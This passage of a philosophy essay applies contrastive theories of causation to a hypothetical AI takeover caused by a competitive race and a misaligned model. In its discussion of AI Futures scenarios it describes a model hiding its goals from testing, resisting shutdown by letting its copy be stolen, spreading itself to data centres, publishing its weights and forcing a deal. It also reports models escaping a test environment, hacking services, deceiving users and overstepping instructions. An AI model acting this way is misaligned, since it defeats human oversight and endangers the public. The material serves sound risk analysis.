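A more general reply is that anyone who asks a causal question takes some background for granted. Even someone who asks why there was a takeover rather than none assumes that the company existed and had a capable model. Lipton finds the same thing in explanations that deduce an event from laws of nature and facts about the situation, which may look as complete as an explanation can be. Someone who explains the rise of mercury in a thermometer this way typically assumes that the glass stays intact, so the explanation can't show why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass.

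People can also choose the wrong background for the person they are talking to. Gijsbers retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks. "Because that is where the money is," Sutton answers. He takes it for granted that he is going to rob something and explains why he chooses banks. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs anything rather than leading a good life, so the answer is useless to him, even though it isn't circular.

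This reply gives a good reason to ask about a cautious deployment, but no reason to ask about that rather than an aligned deployment. That choice almost entirely determines which cause the contrast test selects, so the test can show that the race was the cause relative to a cautious deployment, but not that it was *the* cause of the takeover.

The wording of a question doesn't always settle what we should take as given, and Sober objects to Hitchcock's proposal on this point. We can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without assuming that those were his only options. Sober thinks that what we should take as given depends on the details of the proposed explanation. An engineer could accept that a cautious deployment was possible and still refuse to take the misaligned model as given.

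The background can also contain the most alarming fact. The race may explain why the company did not hold back its misaligned model, but not why it had a misaligned model.

### A third level of pressure

So far the pressure has been either high or low, and the outcome contrast has made all the difference. But "low" is vague, and the cause contrast turns out to matter as well. Suppose there are three levels of pressure:

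| Level of pressure | Testing before release | What follows if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Race | None | A takeover |
| Regulated competition | One month, required by law | A takeover, a month later |
| Pause | Six months, while nobody releases anything | A cautious deployment |

We assume here that the six months of testing the safety staff wanted would expose the model's hidden goals, but one month would not. The race actually happened.

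If the outcome contrast is still cautious deployment, a race rather than a pause caused the takeover, because a pause would have led to cautious deployment. The claim that a race rather than regulated competition caused the takeover is false, because the takeover would still have happened under regulated competition. This claim fails in the same way as the one about McEnroe, whose tension affected how he served but not whether he did. The choice between a race and regulated competition affected only when the takeover happened, so the claim becomes true if we change the outcome contrast to a takeover a month later.

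Two people could therefore agree to compare the race with a cautious deployment and still disagree about whether the race caused the takeover, because they have different cautious deployments in mind. A campaigner for a pause would say that the race caused it, while a regulator who had hoped for a month of compulsory testing would have to admit that, compared with that plan, it did not.

They could not settle the matter by comparing the race with "anything less intense", because the phrase covers both regulated competition and a pause, which lead to different outcomes. Northcott holds that causation is not well defined in mixed cases like this one. If the law had required six months of testing instead of one, both alternatives would have led to a cautious deployment, and the claim that the race caused the takeover would have been true relative to either.

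Suppose instead that the competition had been regulated. The company obeys the law, tests for a month, finds nothing and releases the model, which takes over. In that case, regulated competition rather than a pause caused a takeover rather than a cautious deployment. Competitive pressure is still a cause of the takeover, even though few people would call this a race.

Misalignment can also have more than two values. In the story, the model had a goal that led it to seize control. Its makers might instead have given it the goals they intended, a milder unintended goal such as pleasing users at the expense of accuracy, or a different goal that would also have led it to seize control. Relative to the intended goals, the actual goal caused a takeover rather than an aligned deployment. Relative to the milder goal, it caused a takeover rather than no takeover, but it did not cause a takeover rather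 than an aligned deployment, because the model would still have been misaligned with the milder goal. Relative to the other dangerous goal, it made no difference to whether a takeover happened.

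## Facts that change which cause is selected

A contrast specifies an alternative outcome, but what would have produced that outcome depends on facts about the company, its rivals and the AI model. The verdicts so far assumed that lower pressure would have left the model's goals unchanged, that caution would have prevented the takeover, and that the company could have had an aligned model to release. Any of these assumptions could easily be false, and the answers to the two questions would then change.

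### When the race also causes the misalignment

In the original equations, the pressure had no effect on the model's goals. Suppose instead that a company under pressure cuts back its safety work during training, and that with more time its researchers would have given the model the intended goals. The misalignment variable M now depends on the pressure variable P.

With a single variable for pressure, the contrast test, strictly applied, does not select the race as the answer to either question, even though the race now does more harm than before. Changing the pressure from high to low makes the model aligned and the release slow. This is neither a cautious deployment, because the model is aligned, nor an aligned deployment, because the release is slow.

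The solution is to separate the pressure during training, P₁, from the pressure at the time of release, P₂:

- M = P₁, because the model is misaligned when the company trains it under high pressure.
- R = P₂, because the company rushes the release when the pressure is high at that point.
- T = M × R, as before.

If we lower only the pressure at release, the company holds back its misaligned model (a cautious deployment), and if we lower only the pressure during training, it rushes out an aligned one (an aligned deployment). Competitive pressure therefore explains why there was a takeover rather than either of these outcomes, although it acts at a different time in each case. It also explains why there was a takeover rather than a slow release of an aligned model, which neither racing nor misalignment could explain alone in the original story.

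Misalignment still answers the second question too. An engineer who blames the model's goals and a critic who blames the neglected safety work are naming two causes in the same causal chain. The critic names the earlier one, which explains why the company had a misaligned model.

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027, shows how this might happen. The leading US company, OpenBrain, is only a month ahead of two domestic rivals and uses 3% of its computing power for safety. It also lets its model reason in a form that people cannot read, because this makes the model more capable. One rival, NeuroMorph, quickly copies the method. The other, Elaris Labs, at first refuses because unreadable reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and it falls further behind. In this scenario, competition affects the choice of training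 method as well as the amount of safety work.

Competition can also have the opposite effect. In the same scenario, NeuroMorph releases a model under market pressure, and a flaw that the model knowingly leaves in hospital software kills four patients. After a public outcry and further evidence of bad behaviour, the company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. According to the scenario's commentary, more competitors would also mean a wider variety of models, making it more likely both that somebody builds an aligned one and that somebody builds a misaligned one.

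The commentary gives little weight in the plot to the effect of racing on safety spending, because OpenBrain spent only 3% on alignment in an earlier scenario where it had no close domestic rivals. If a company would neglect alignment whatever its competitors did, lowering P₁ would not change the original verdicts.

### Does competition shorten testing?

The equation R = P is also a factual claim, and recent evidence for it is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to assess dangerous models. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, the company said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. A competitor's behaviour could therefore affect OpenAI's safeguards, but the revision is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered them.

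In 2026 OpenAI slowed down several times. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

The clearest case came a month later. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions.

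OpenAI was under competitive pressure at the time. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes a "breakneck" pace of releases, with GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more models later that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if all held back but has a reason not to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult.

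There was also pressure to be careful, which a single variable for pressure leaves out. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced the delay during a wider push within the industry to slow down, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

The decision also does not fit the earlier calculation in favour of deploying first, which counted only a catastrophe that would harm every competitor. A model that deceives its users mostly harms the company that sells it, so the company has a selfish reason to hold it back. This reason is much weaker when the fault is hidden, as in the takeover story, where the safety staff have not yet found anything wrong.

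GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that companies under pressure don't always release their models. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do with a dangerous model that had passed its tests so far. We also don't know how long OpenAI would have tested its models without rivals, which is the comparison the contrast test needs.

### When caution only delays the takeover

Suppose the model hides its goals so well that six months of testing would not expose them. Under low pressure, the company tests the model, finds nothing and releases it, and the takeover happens six months later. No level of pressure now leads to a cautious deployment, whereas a pause did in the earlier version with three levels of pressure.

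The question "Why did a takeover happen rather than a cautious deployment?" then has a false presupposition, because a takeover would have happened even with caution. Suppose a patient dies of an incurable disease after a hospital runs out of a drug that would have given him another month. If his family ask why he died rather than recovering, the doctor should correct the question, since the drug would not have cured him. She can still cite the shortage to explain why he died in March rather than April. The race likewise explains only the timing of the takeover, as it did in the comparison with regulated competition.

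The but-for test is awkward here because its result depends on whether a takeover six months later would have been the same event. If so, the race was not a but-for cause of the takeover; otherwise, it was. The contrast test avoids this problem by making us specify which later outcome we are comparing the takeover with.

A genuine safety delay can be short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would expand its testing because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. By 3 September, less than four weeks later, the company was launching the model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), with the most powerful of these abilities available only to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was worried about the model's abilities rather than a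 hidden goal, and the limits on access may have mattered more than the delay. But a few weeks would probably not be enough to find a goal that a capable model was trying to hide.

Beaumont describes OpenAI's caution over GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says OpenAI was scrapping the release. A delay can prevent a disaster if people use the time to develop a better test or train an aligned replacement.

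Companies also have reasons to deploy that don't depend on rivals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a six-premise argument that advanced AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. One premise is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy powerful AI systems that can plan. Another is that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". A useful model that looked safe would tempt even a company with no competitors. Carlsmith lists competition as one risk factor for bad deployment decisions, along with deception and the number of relevant actors. He first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

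Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. If they are right, one company's restraint changes only which company causes the disaster, unless the others stop too. It therefore matters whether "low pressure" means that one company ignores the race or that the whole race slows down.

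OpenAI has made a milder version of this point, saying that technical work inside individual companies will not be enough without shared standards, including standards for when to slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. But it does not want to end competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

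### When the model resists

AI Futures' earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), has two endings that come close to a contrast test. In both, OpenBrain finds evidence that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is close behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4's successors eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, it shuts Agent-4 down, and humans keep control. Since both endings start with the same misaligned model, they suggest that racing rather than slowing down caused the takeover.

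This depends on Agent-4's accepting the shutdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now admits it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". In the later scenario by AI Futures, it resists in several steps:

1. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its goals. It works on OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.
2. In China, the copy forms an alliance with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned.
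3. After a week of tests, the US president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. China freezes its copies as well, but Agent-4 has already sent others to data centres around the world.
4. It publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. More than a dozen countries do.
5. The two misaligned AIs gain enough military power to force a deal. They get three-quarters of space, and humans and Elaris's aligned model keep Earth and the remaining quarter.

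In this ending, humans keep Earth but permanently lose most of what they might have had, so we can't describe it with a variable that is either 1 for a takeover or 0 for none. The shutdown may well avoid something worse, but it does not return the world to safety. The answer to the first question therefore depends on whether we count such a deal as a successful outcome of caution, and few people would.

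The order also comes too late, because the hackers have already stolen a copy. Keeping Agent-4 away from the company's security a month earlier might have achieved more than shutting it down after the theft. A useful cause contrast therefore has to specify both when the company becomes cautious and how cautious it is.

The later scenario does not show what resistance alone would have done to the slowdown ending, because it also gives OpenBrain two close domestic rivals and assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government reacts somewhat more competently. Its ending could easily have been different too, since the scenario's notes describe the deal collapsing, followed by a world war, as another plausible outcome. Fictional scenarios like these can help find hidden assumptions, but they are weak evidence about what a real AI would do.

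### When no aligned model was possible in time

Now suppose that nobody could have built an aligned model before the release date. The equations still imply that an aligned model would not have taken over, so misalignment still passes the test for the second question. The test depends only on what would have happened if the model had been aligned, not on whether anyone could have aligned it. But the company could not have deployed an aligned model. Similarly, antibiotics would have saved many people from the plague in 1348, but no town council could have supplied them.

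The phrase "in time" also contains a hidden assumption about the race. If five more years of research would have solved the problem, the company lacked an aligned model partly because it was in a hurry. The pressure during training then helps answer the second question, as it did when racing caused the misalignment. If more time would not have helped, the race cannot explain why the model was misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods are hopeless for superintelligence and want governments to stop its development. For them, the useful question is why anyone built the system at all, and the race may be a good answer.

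Carlsmith's weaker premise is that an aligned system is "much harder" to build. Such a system is still available to a company willing to do the extra work, and competitive pressure makes companies less willing. In AI Futures' scenario, Elaris builds an aligned model during the race, although it is less capable than Agent-4 until the government gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. The scenario's main writer admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, so the team itself disagrees about how available an aligned system would be.

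In a takeover story, harder alignment can partly make up for weaker competitive pressure, and vice versa. If alignment is fairly easy and governments are competent, only very strong pressure could explain why companies keep deploying dangerous systems. If alignment is extremely hard, or the systems are extremely capable, mild pressure may be enough.

The speed of events also affects which cause is selected. In fast scenarios, one system becomes so powerful so quickly that nobody can stop it after deployment. Competition may explain why a company built it in a hurry, but isn't needed to explain what happens next. In slow scenarios, companies deploy misaligned systems for years, often despite visible accidents. Their failure to stop needs explaining, and competitive pressure is the obvious explanation.

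Harder alignment is not always more dangerous. If every attempt to fix a system failed, there would probably be many early accidents, and people might stop before building anything powerful enough to take over. The worst case may be one in which small fixes work well on weaker systems, people increasingly trust them, and the fixes then fail on a stronger system. A race is especially dangerous in that case because the early successes make continuing look safe.

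### Dividing up the risk

In real cases, caution and alignment would change the chance of a takeover without determining whether it happens. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. In this example, pressure affects both how a company handles its model and the chance that the model is aligned.

| Pressure | Chance that the model is aligned | Chance of takeover if misaligned | Chance of takeover if aligned |
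|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 60% | 2% |
| Low | 70% | 10% | 1% |

To find the total risk, we weight each chance of takeover by how likely that kind of model is:

- **High pressure:** 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2% = 42.6%
- **Low pressure:** 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

Lowering the pressure therefore reduces the risk by 38.9 percentage points, both because companies handle their models more cautiously and because more of the models are aligned.

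If we add the caution first and leave the chance of alignment at 30%, the risk falls to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%, so we credit caution with 35.3 points. Raising the chance of alignment to 70% then removes only another 3.6 points.

If we improve alignment first, while the companies are still in a hurry, the risk falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2% = 19.4%. Better alignment now accounts for 23.2 percentage points of the total reduction, and caution accounts for the remaining 15.7. Caution prevents more takeovers when more models are misaligned, so it accounts for more of the reduction if we add it before improving alignment. Each improvement accounts for 19.6 more points if it comes first than if it comes second.

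Neither order has a better claim to be the right one. A common compromise is the *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. With two factors there are only two orders:

| Order | Caution | Better alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
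| Caution first | 35.3 | 3.6 | 38.9 |
| Better alignment first | 15.7 | 23.2 | 38.9 |
| Shapley average | 25.5 | 13.4 | 38.9 |

On average, then, caution gets almost twice as much credit as better alignment, even though about 99% of the takeovers under high pressure involve a misaligned model (42 of the 42.6 points). How often a factor is present when things go wrong is a poor guide to how much we would gain by changing it.

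In the original story, fixing either factor prevents the whole takeover, so the Shapley average always gives each factor a half share and adds nothing to the but-for test.

The other changes to the facts greatly affect the shares. Suppose caution only delays the takeover, so that a misaligned model has a 60% chance of eventually taking over under low pressure too. The average then gives caution only 0.5 points and better alignment 23.4. If no aligned model is possible at either level of pressure, caution lowers the risk from 60% to 10% and gets all 50 points.

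Even if everyone agrees about the facts, the average depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare the race with. The baseline so far has been low pressure, under which 70% of models are aligned. An engineer might instead compare the race with a world in which companies are cautious and every model is aligned, where the risk is 1%. Caution and alignment together would then reduce the risk by 41.6 points. Caution removes 35.3 points if it comes first but only 1 if it comes second, for an average of 18.15. Alignment removes 40.6 points if it comes first and 6.3 if it comes second, for an average of 23.45.

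Alignment now has the larger share, although the risks under high pressure are the same as before. The Shapley average removes the effect of the order in which we add improvements, but we still have to choose which improvements to consider and how large to make them.

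## Whether the contrast changes the cause or only what is worth saying

A regulator who compares what happened with a cautious deployment can say, "The race, not misalignment, caused the takeover." An engineer who compares it with an aligned deployment can say the reverse. They agree about every fact in the story. Either both are right, or at least one is saying something false that suits the conversation.

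Schaffer begins with an everyday case in which a drunk driver crashes on a bad road. An engineer who has studied the road says its poor condition caused the accident, but a detective denies this and says the drunk driver caused it. *Contextualists* about causation think both can be right, because whether "C caused E" is true can vary with the contrasts relevant to a conversation. *Invariantists* think that whether the road caused the accident depends only on the facts, and that the conversation affects only what is worth saying. On their view the road did cause it, so the detective's denial is false even if it is useful.

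If the invariantists are right, the race and the misalignment both caused the takeover, whatever question people ask. A different question may lead people to mention a different cause, but it doesn't clear anyone of blame. Lewis held this view, and Schaffer calls it orthodox, though he also lists a fair number of recent contextualists.

### Can irrelevance explain the denials?

Invariantists usually rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, and so object to remarks that are true but unhelpful. Under Grice's rules, speakers should have good evidence, say enough but not too much, be clear and be relevant. Schaffer applies these rules to a forest ranger who says that oxygen caused the fire. She has good evidence and is informative and clear. The only rule she could be breaking is relevance, since her colleagues want to know what ignited the oxygen.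 Schaffer then gives three reasons why irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, and we can apply each to the takeover.

One of Schaffer's arguments is that irrelevant truths don't sound false. Kierkegaard tells of a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" People think he is mad, but they feel no urge to disagree with him. But "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" does sound false. Suppose the regulator asks why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, and someone answers that the model's misalignment caused it. This is a poor answer, but it probably doesn't sound false to most people. McEnroe would have served without the tension, whereas the takeover wouldn't have happened without the misalignment. The argument is therefore weaker here than in Schaffer's example.

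His point about denials applies much better. Nobody answers the madman by saying that the earth is not round, which would be equally irrelevant and also false. But rangers do say that oxygen did not cause the fire, and a regulator could naturally say that misalignment did not cause the takeover. Irrelevance might explain why she doesn't mention misalignment, but it doesn't explain why she denies that it was the cause.

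Speakers can also usually cancel a misleading suggestion. If a referee praises only a philosopher's handwriting, readers will suspect that her philosophy is poor, but the referee can add that he doesn't mean to suggest this. Schaffer thinks a similar addition doesn't help the ranger, who would still sound wrong if she said that oxygen caused the fire but that she didn't mean to suggest the lightning played no role. In the takeover case, however, "Misalignment caused the takeover, but I don't mean to suggest that the race played no role" sounds sensible even in reply to the regulator, as an invariantist would expect.

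So only the argument about denials has its full force in the takeover case. Schaffer does not claim the three arguments are decisive, and he accepts that some of the judgments behind them could be mistakes.

### Causation with two places

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, hold that causation relates only a cause and an effect. They agree that a cause must make a difference, but they think the circumstances determine which alternatives count, whatever the speakers have in mind. Roughly, C causes E if:

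- C and E both happened, and
- at least one relevant alternative to C would have led to something significantly different from E.

Schaffer tests a causal claim against whichever alternative the speakers are considering, while Montminy and Russo need only one suitable alternative, even if nobody has thought of it. An aligned model is a suitable alternative to a misaligned one, and low pressure is a suitable alternative to high pressure. Either would have prevented the takeover, so by Montminy and Russo's test both misalignment and high pressure caused it.

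The absence of a cause is always a relevant alternative, and so is anything between its absence and what actually happened, such as a smaller dose of a poison. Other alternatives are relevant because of a statistical, functional, social, moral or prudential norm. Norms depend on people, but Montminy and Russo deny that they depend on the conversation. Suppose your flowers wilted because you left to care for your ill mother. You had a better reason to go than to stay, but your not watering the flowers was still a cause of their wilting, because you had *some* reason to water them. Likewise, the company may have had excellent commercial reasons to hurry, but it also had some reason to keep testing. Its failure to keep testing was therefore a cause of the takeover, even in a conversation only about the commercial reasons.

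"Significantly different" is vague, and Montminy and Russo accept that in borderline cases speakers may either call something a cause or decline to. They think McEnroe's tension is a borderline cause of his serve. A race that brought the takeover forward by only a month might be another borderline case. But all vague words allow speakers this choice, so it does not show that "cause" is special.

### Did the facts change, or only the conversation?

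Montminy and Russo also argue that some of the contextualists' examples change the facts when they should change only the conversation. One of these examples comes from Hitchcock, who used it to question whether there is a single causal relation. Captain and Assistant are on a mission to kill Victim. Captain yells "Fire!", and Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. It is hard to say whether the yell caused Victim's survival.

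Northcott fills in the details in two ways. In one version, a crowd is carrying Victim out of range and the assassins have lost sight of each other, so yelling is Captain's only chance. The yell does not seem to cause Victim's survival, since Victim would have got away anyway. In the other, the assassins are on a balcony with plenty of time, and Captain is supposed to give a silent signal but yells on impulse. Here the yell does seem to save Victim's life. Northcott counts this in favour of contextualism. Montminy and Russo accept both verdicts but point out that the two versions describe different events, so any invariantist would also expect the answers to differ.

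They make the same complaint about a case of Schaffer's. A terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off, so he uses his left forefinger instead. Few people would say that the bite caused the explosion. The bite does seem to be a cause if the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head, because then the bomb would not have exploded. But this adds a new fact to the situation, that the dog might well have bitten off his head.

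Much of the disagreement about a takeover could be about the facts. If one person thinks caution would have prevented the takeover and another thinks it would only have delayed it, both contextualists and invariantists would expect them to name different causes. But the regulator and the engineer are discussing the same company, model and four possible histories, and neither is mistaken about any of them, so an invariantist still has to explain the regulator's denial.

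The simpler of Montminy and Russo's two possible explanations is that "caused" often means "was *the* cause of", and everyone agrees that people's interests affect what they call "the" cause. The rangers would see no point in saying that oxygen was *a* cause of the fire, but they probably wouldn't call the statement false. This explanation fits the takeover well, since the regulator would surely hesitate to deny that misalignment was *a* cause. Schaffer doubts that the word "the" can explain everything, because people sometimes select several causes at once. His engineer might name both the potholes and a missing stop sign as causes and still treat other factors as background.

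The other explanation concerns what speakers leave unsaid. If Roger has scraped his knee, someone might tell him that he is not going to die. This is literally false, because Roger is mortal, but everyone understands it to mean that he won't die of the scrape. Montminy and Russo use the same idea to explain why people can deny that Socrates's drinking hemlock *at noon* caused his death, when they mean that the time of day made no difference. Similarly, when the regulator denies that misalignment caused the takeover, the regulator could mean that it did not cause a takeover as opposed to a cautious deployment.

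This would answer Schaffer's point about denials, but it would also leave the two sides disagreeing only about whether the regulator's sentence is literally true. Both would accept that she conveys a contrast and that what she conveys is true.

### Denials that nobody would accept

Another objection is that contextualism makes too many denials of causation true. Suppose an assassin considers putting 10 mg of poison in a man's coffee but puts in 5 mg, and the man dies. The people discussing the murder have only the larger dose in mind as the alternative, and one of them wishes the man had survived. The larger dose would also have killed him. According to Montminy and Russo, Schaffer's theory therefore implies that these people could truly say that putting 5 mg of poison in the coffee was not a cause of the death, though nobody would be tempted to say so.

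Similarly, suppose the company had considered only two training methods, and each would have produced a model that seized control. If the other dangerous model is the only alternative under consideration, the company could truly say that its model's goals did not cause a takeover rather than an aligned deployment. It would be outrageous to say this without the "rather than" clause. A contextualist might reply that anyone who mentions an aligned deployment is already thinking of an aligned model, so the company could not exclude that alternative for long.

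In another respect, the takeover suits Schaffer's theory better than the forest fire does. He admits that if "oxygen caused the fire" has no clear meaning for the rangers, its denial should have none either, yet they easily deny it. The regulator, however, can contrast a misaligned model with an aligned one. The claim that the model's being misaligned rather than aligned caused a takeover rather than a cautious deployment has a definite meaning and is false, so on a contextualist reading her denial is true.

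### Where the two contrasts come from

If "C caused E" contains two unspoken contrasts, something about language has to supply them, and Schaffer concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what does. Linguists have independent reasons to think that speakers keep track of the question under discussion, and a question comes with a set of alternatives. "Who ate the cookies?", asked about John, Billy and Mary, has eight possible answers, from all of them to none. But a causal claim needs alternatives to both the cause and the effect, and a single question may not provide both, or even one. Suppose a king eats some soup and dies, and his courtiers wonder whether there is a connection. They take it for granted that he ate the soup and that he died, so they are not considering alternatives to either.

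The questions about the takeover have a milder form of this problem. "Why did a takeover happen rather than a cautious deployment?" gives a contrast for the outcome but not for the cause, so we don't know whether to compare the race with regulated competition or with a pause.

Schaffer's tentative solution is that causal claims always raise a double question, "What happened, and why?", and that each half supplies one set of alternatives. He wants evidence for this beyond its usefulness to his view. He also can't explain how the word "caused" would pick up the contrasts, since it doesn't work like "I". If Ann says "I'm thirsty", others have to report that *she* is thirsty, but the detective can report the engineer's claim about the road in the engineer's own words. Schaffer concludes that nobody on either side yet has a decent account of how causal claims depend on context.

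The lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* (2015) argue that contrasts solve the harder puzzles about causation only if we can say which contrasts are admissible. The context of a claim determines which are, and once we account for the context, the contrasts are redundant.

McDonnell (2015), in *Counterfactuals and Counterparts*, develops a theory that uses context without contrasts, in which context affects how speakers represent an event. Suppose Bill holds a party in a penthouse. Bill might say that with different guests it would have been a different party, while his neighbours, who care only about the noise, might say it would have been the same one. They therefore have different ideas of what it would take for the party not to have happened. Similarly, the regulator may think of the release as essentially hurried, so that it would not have happened if the company had waited. The engineer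 may think of it as essentially the release of a misaligned model, so that it would not have happened if the model had been aligned. McDonnell hopes to explain why causal talk varies in this way while keeping causation itself independent of anyone's mind.

### What would have happened instead

Schaffer's test depends on what would have followed from the cause contrast, not on whether the cause contrast would have happened. Steglich-Petersen (2016), in *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, thinks this is a mistake. Suppose someone says that Susan's stealing a bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest, and that if she hadn't stolen the bicycle, she would have stolen some skis. He thinks these statements contradict each other, but they are compatible on the contrastive theory, because the first concerns only what would have happened if she had bought the bicycle.

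Céspedes defended the contrastive theory in 2015 with a version of the example in which Susan is a kleptomaniac who would have stolen something else. He thinks that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it still caused her arrest. Steglich-Petersen answers that this is counterintuitive, but he admits that his objection isn't enough by itself, because Céspedes doesn't share the intuition. Steglich-Petersen also argues separately that ordinary two-place causation can explain the same examples.

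In a close parallel involving the takeover, a campaigner says that a race rather than a pause caused it, then admits that without the race there would have been regulated competition, because nobody was going to agree to a pause. Her two remarks seem compatible, since she may know what a pause would have achieved and that it was never likely. But a listener who heard only the first could fairly feel misled.

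In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, Céspedes and Baumann (2022) propose a form of contextualism that they consider compatible with both contrastive and two-place causation.

### Contrasts in explanation only

Another option is to accept contrasts in explanations but keep them out of causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the contrast in a why-question may merely select which of an event's causes we should mention. Sober does not take sides on causal selection, but his account of contrastive explanation shows how this could work. On his account, X explains why E happened rather than A if:

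- X caused E,
- X also caused A not to happen, and
- X made E more likely than A.

The race caused the takeover, prevented a cautious deployment, and made the takeover the more likely of the two, so it explains why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment. It does not explain why there was a takeover rather than an aligned deployment, because it did not prevent an aligned deployment. The model was misaligned, so an aligned deployment was impossible at any level of competitive pressure. By the same reasoning, misalignment explains why there was a takeover rather than an aligned deployment, but not why there was a takeover rather than a cautious one. These four verdicts match those of the contrast test, but they are about explanation, and both factors are causes of the takeover whichever contrast is used.

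Sober's last condition also means that a cause can fail to explain its effect. Syphilis can be a cause of a patient's paresis without explaining why he developed it rather than not, because most people with syphilis never develop paresis. If a race raised the chance of a takeover from 1% to 10%, the race could likewise be a cause of a takeover without explaining why one happened rather than not.

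This approach has trouble when the relevant contrast is in the cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. The outcome contrast is the same in both claims, so it can't explain why only the first is true. The three levels of pressure have the same structure, since the verdict on the race depended on whether we compared it with a pause or with regulated competition.

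*Interactive causes and causal selection* (2025) approaches selection through causal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, and distinguishes enabling from modifying conditions. The takeover involves such an interaction, since haste does no harm when the model is aligned. But misalignment and the rushed release have the same role in the equation T = M × R, so the form of the interaction gives no reason to select one over the other.

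### Saying that only one factor caused the takeover

Suppose a minister says that only the race caused the takeover. If the invariantists are right, this is false in every conversation, because misalignment was a cause too. It may still be useful to say in a debate about release dates, where everyone takes the model's goals for granted. But the minister could not conclude from it that the people who trained the model had no part in causing the takeover.

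If the contextualists are right, her statement can be true while her audience is thinking of a cautious deployment. It becomes false if a newspaper repeats it to readers who are wondering why the model had dangerous goals. It is also false if the alternative is no takeover, since both factors then pass the contrast test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrastive theory as a kind of middle position, because a causal claim that names all its contrasts is true or false regardless of the conversation. Even if the minister's statement is true, the engineer can also be correct that the model being misaligned rather than aligned caused a takeover rather than an aligned deployment. Few ministers spell out their contrasts, but this one could prevent most of the confusion by saying that high rather than low pressure caused a takeover rather than a cautious deployment.

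## How writers on AI risk disagree about the cause

Writers on AI risk rarely state their contrasts, but we can often guess them from the remedies they recommend, such as better training methods or a treaty to slow the race. Some writers who seem to disagree are giving compatible answers to different questions. Others still disagree after we write the contrasts out, because they also disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

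### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) come close to sorting views by their contrasts. They write that people tend to divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a *structural perspective*, which looks at how competition and other incentives affect the people who build and use AI, and how AI changes those incentives.

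They distinguish these views by the change that each one imagines:

- **Accident:** a more patient, competent or cautious engineer
- **Misuse:** a malicious person with different motives, or without access to the technology
- **Structure:** different incentives for everyone involved

In Schaffer's terms, these are cause contrasts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural view to asking why a slope became so steep, rather than what set off the avalanche. They also mention the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start the First World War and widen it. Historians still argue about this, but if it is true, the railways did harm while working as intended.

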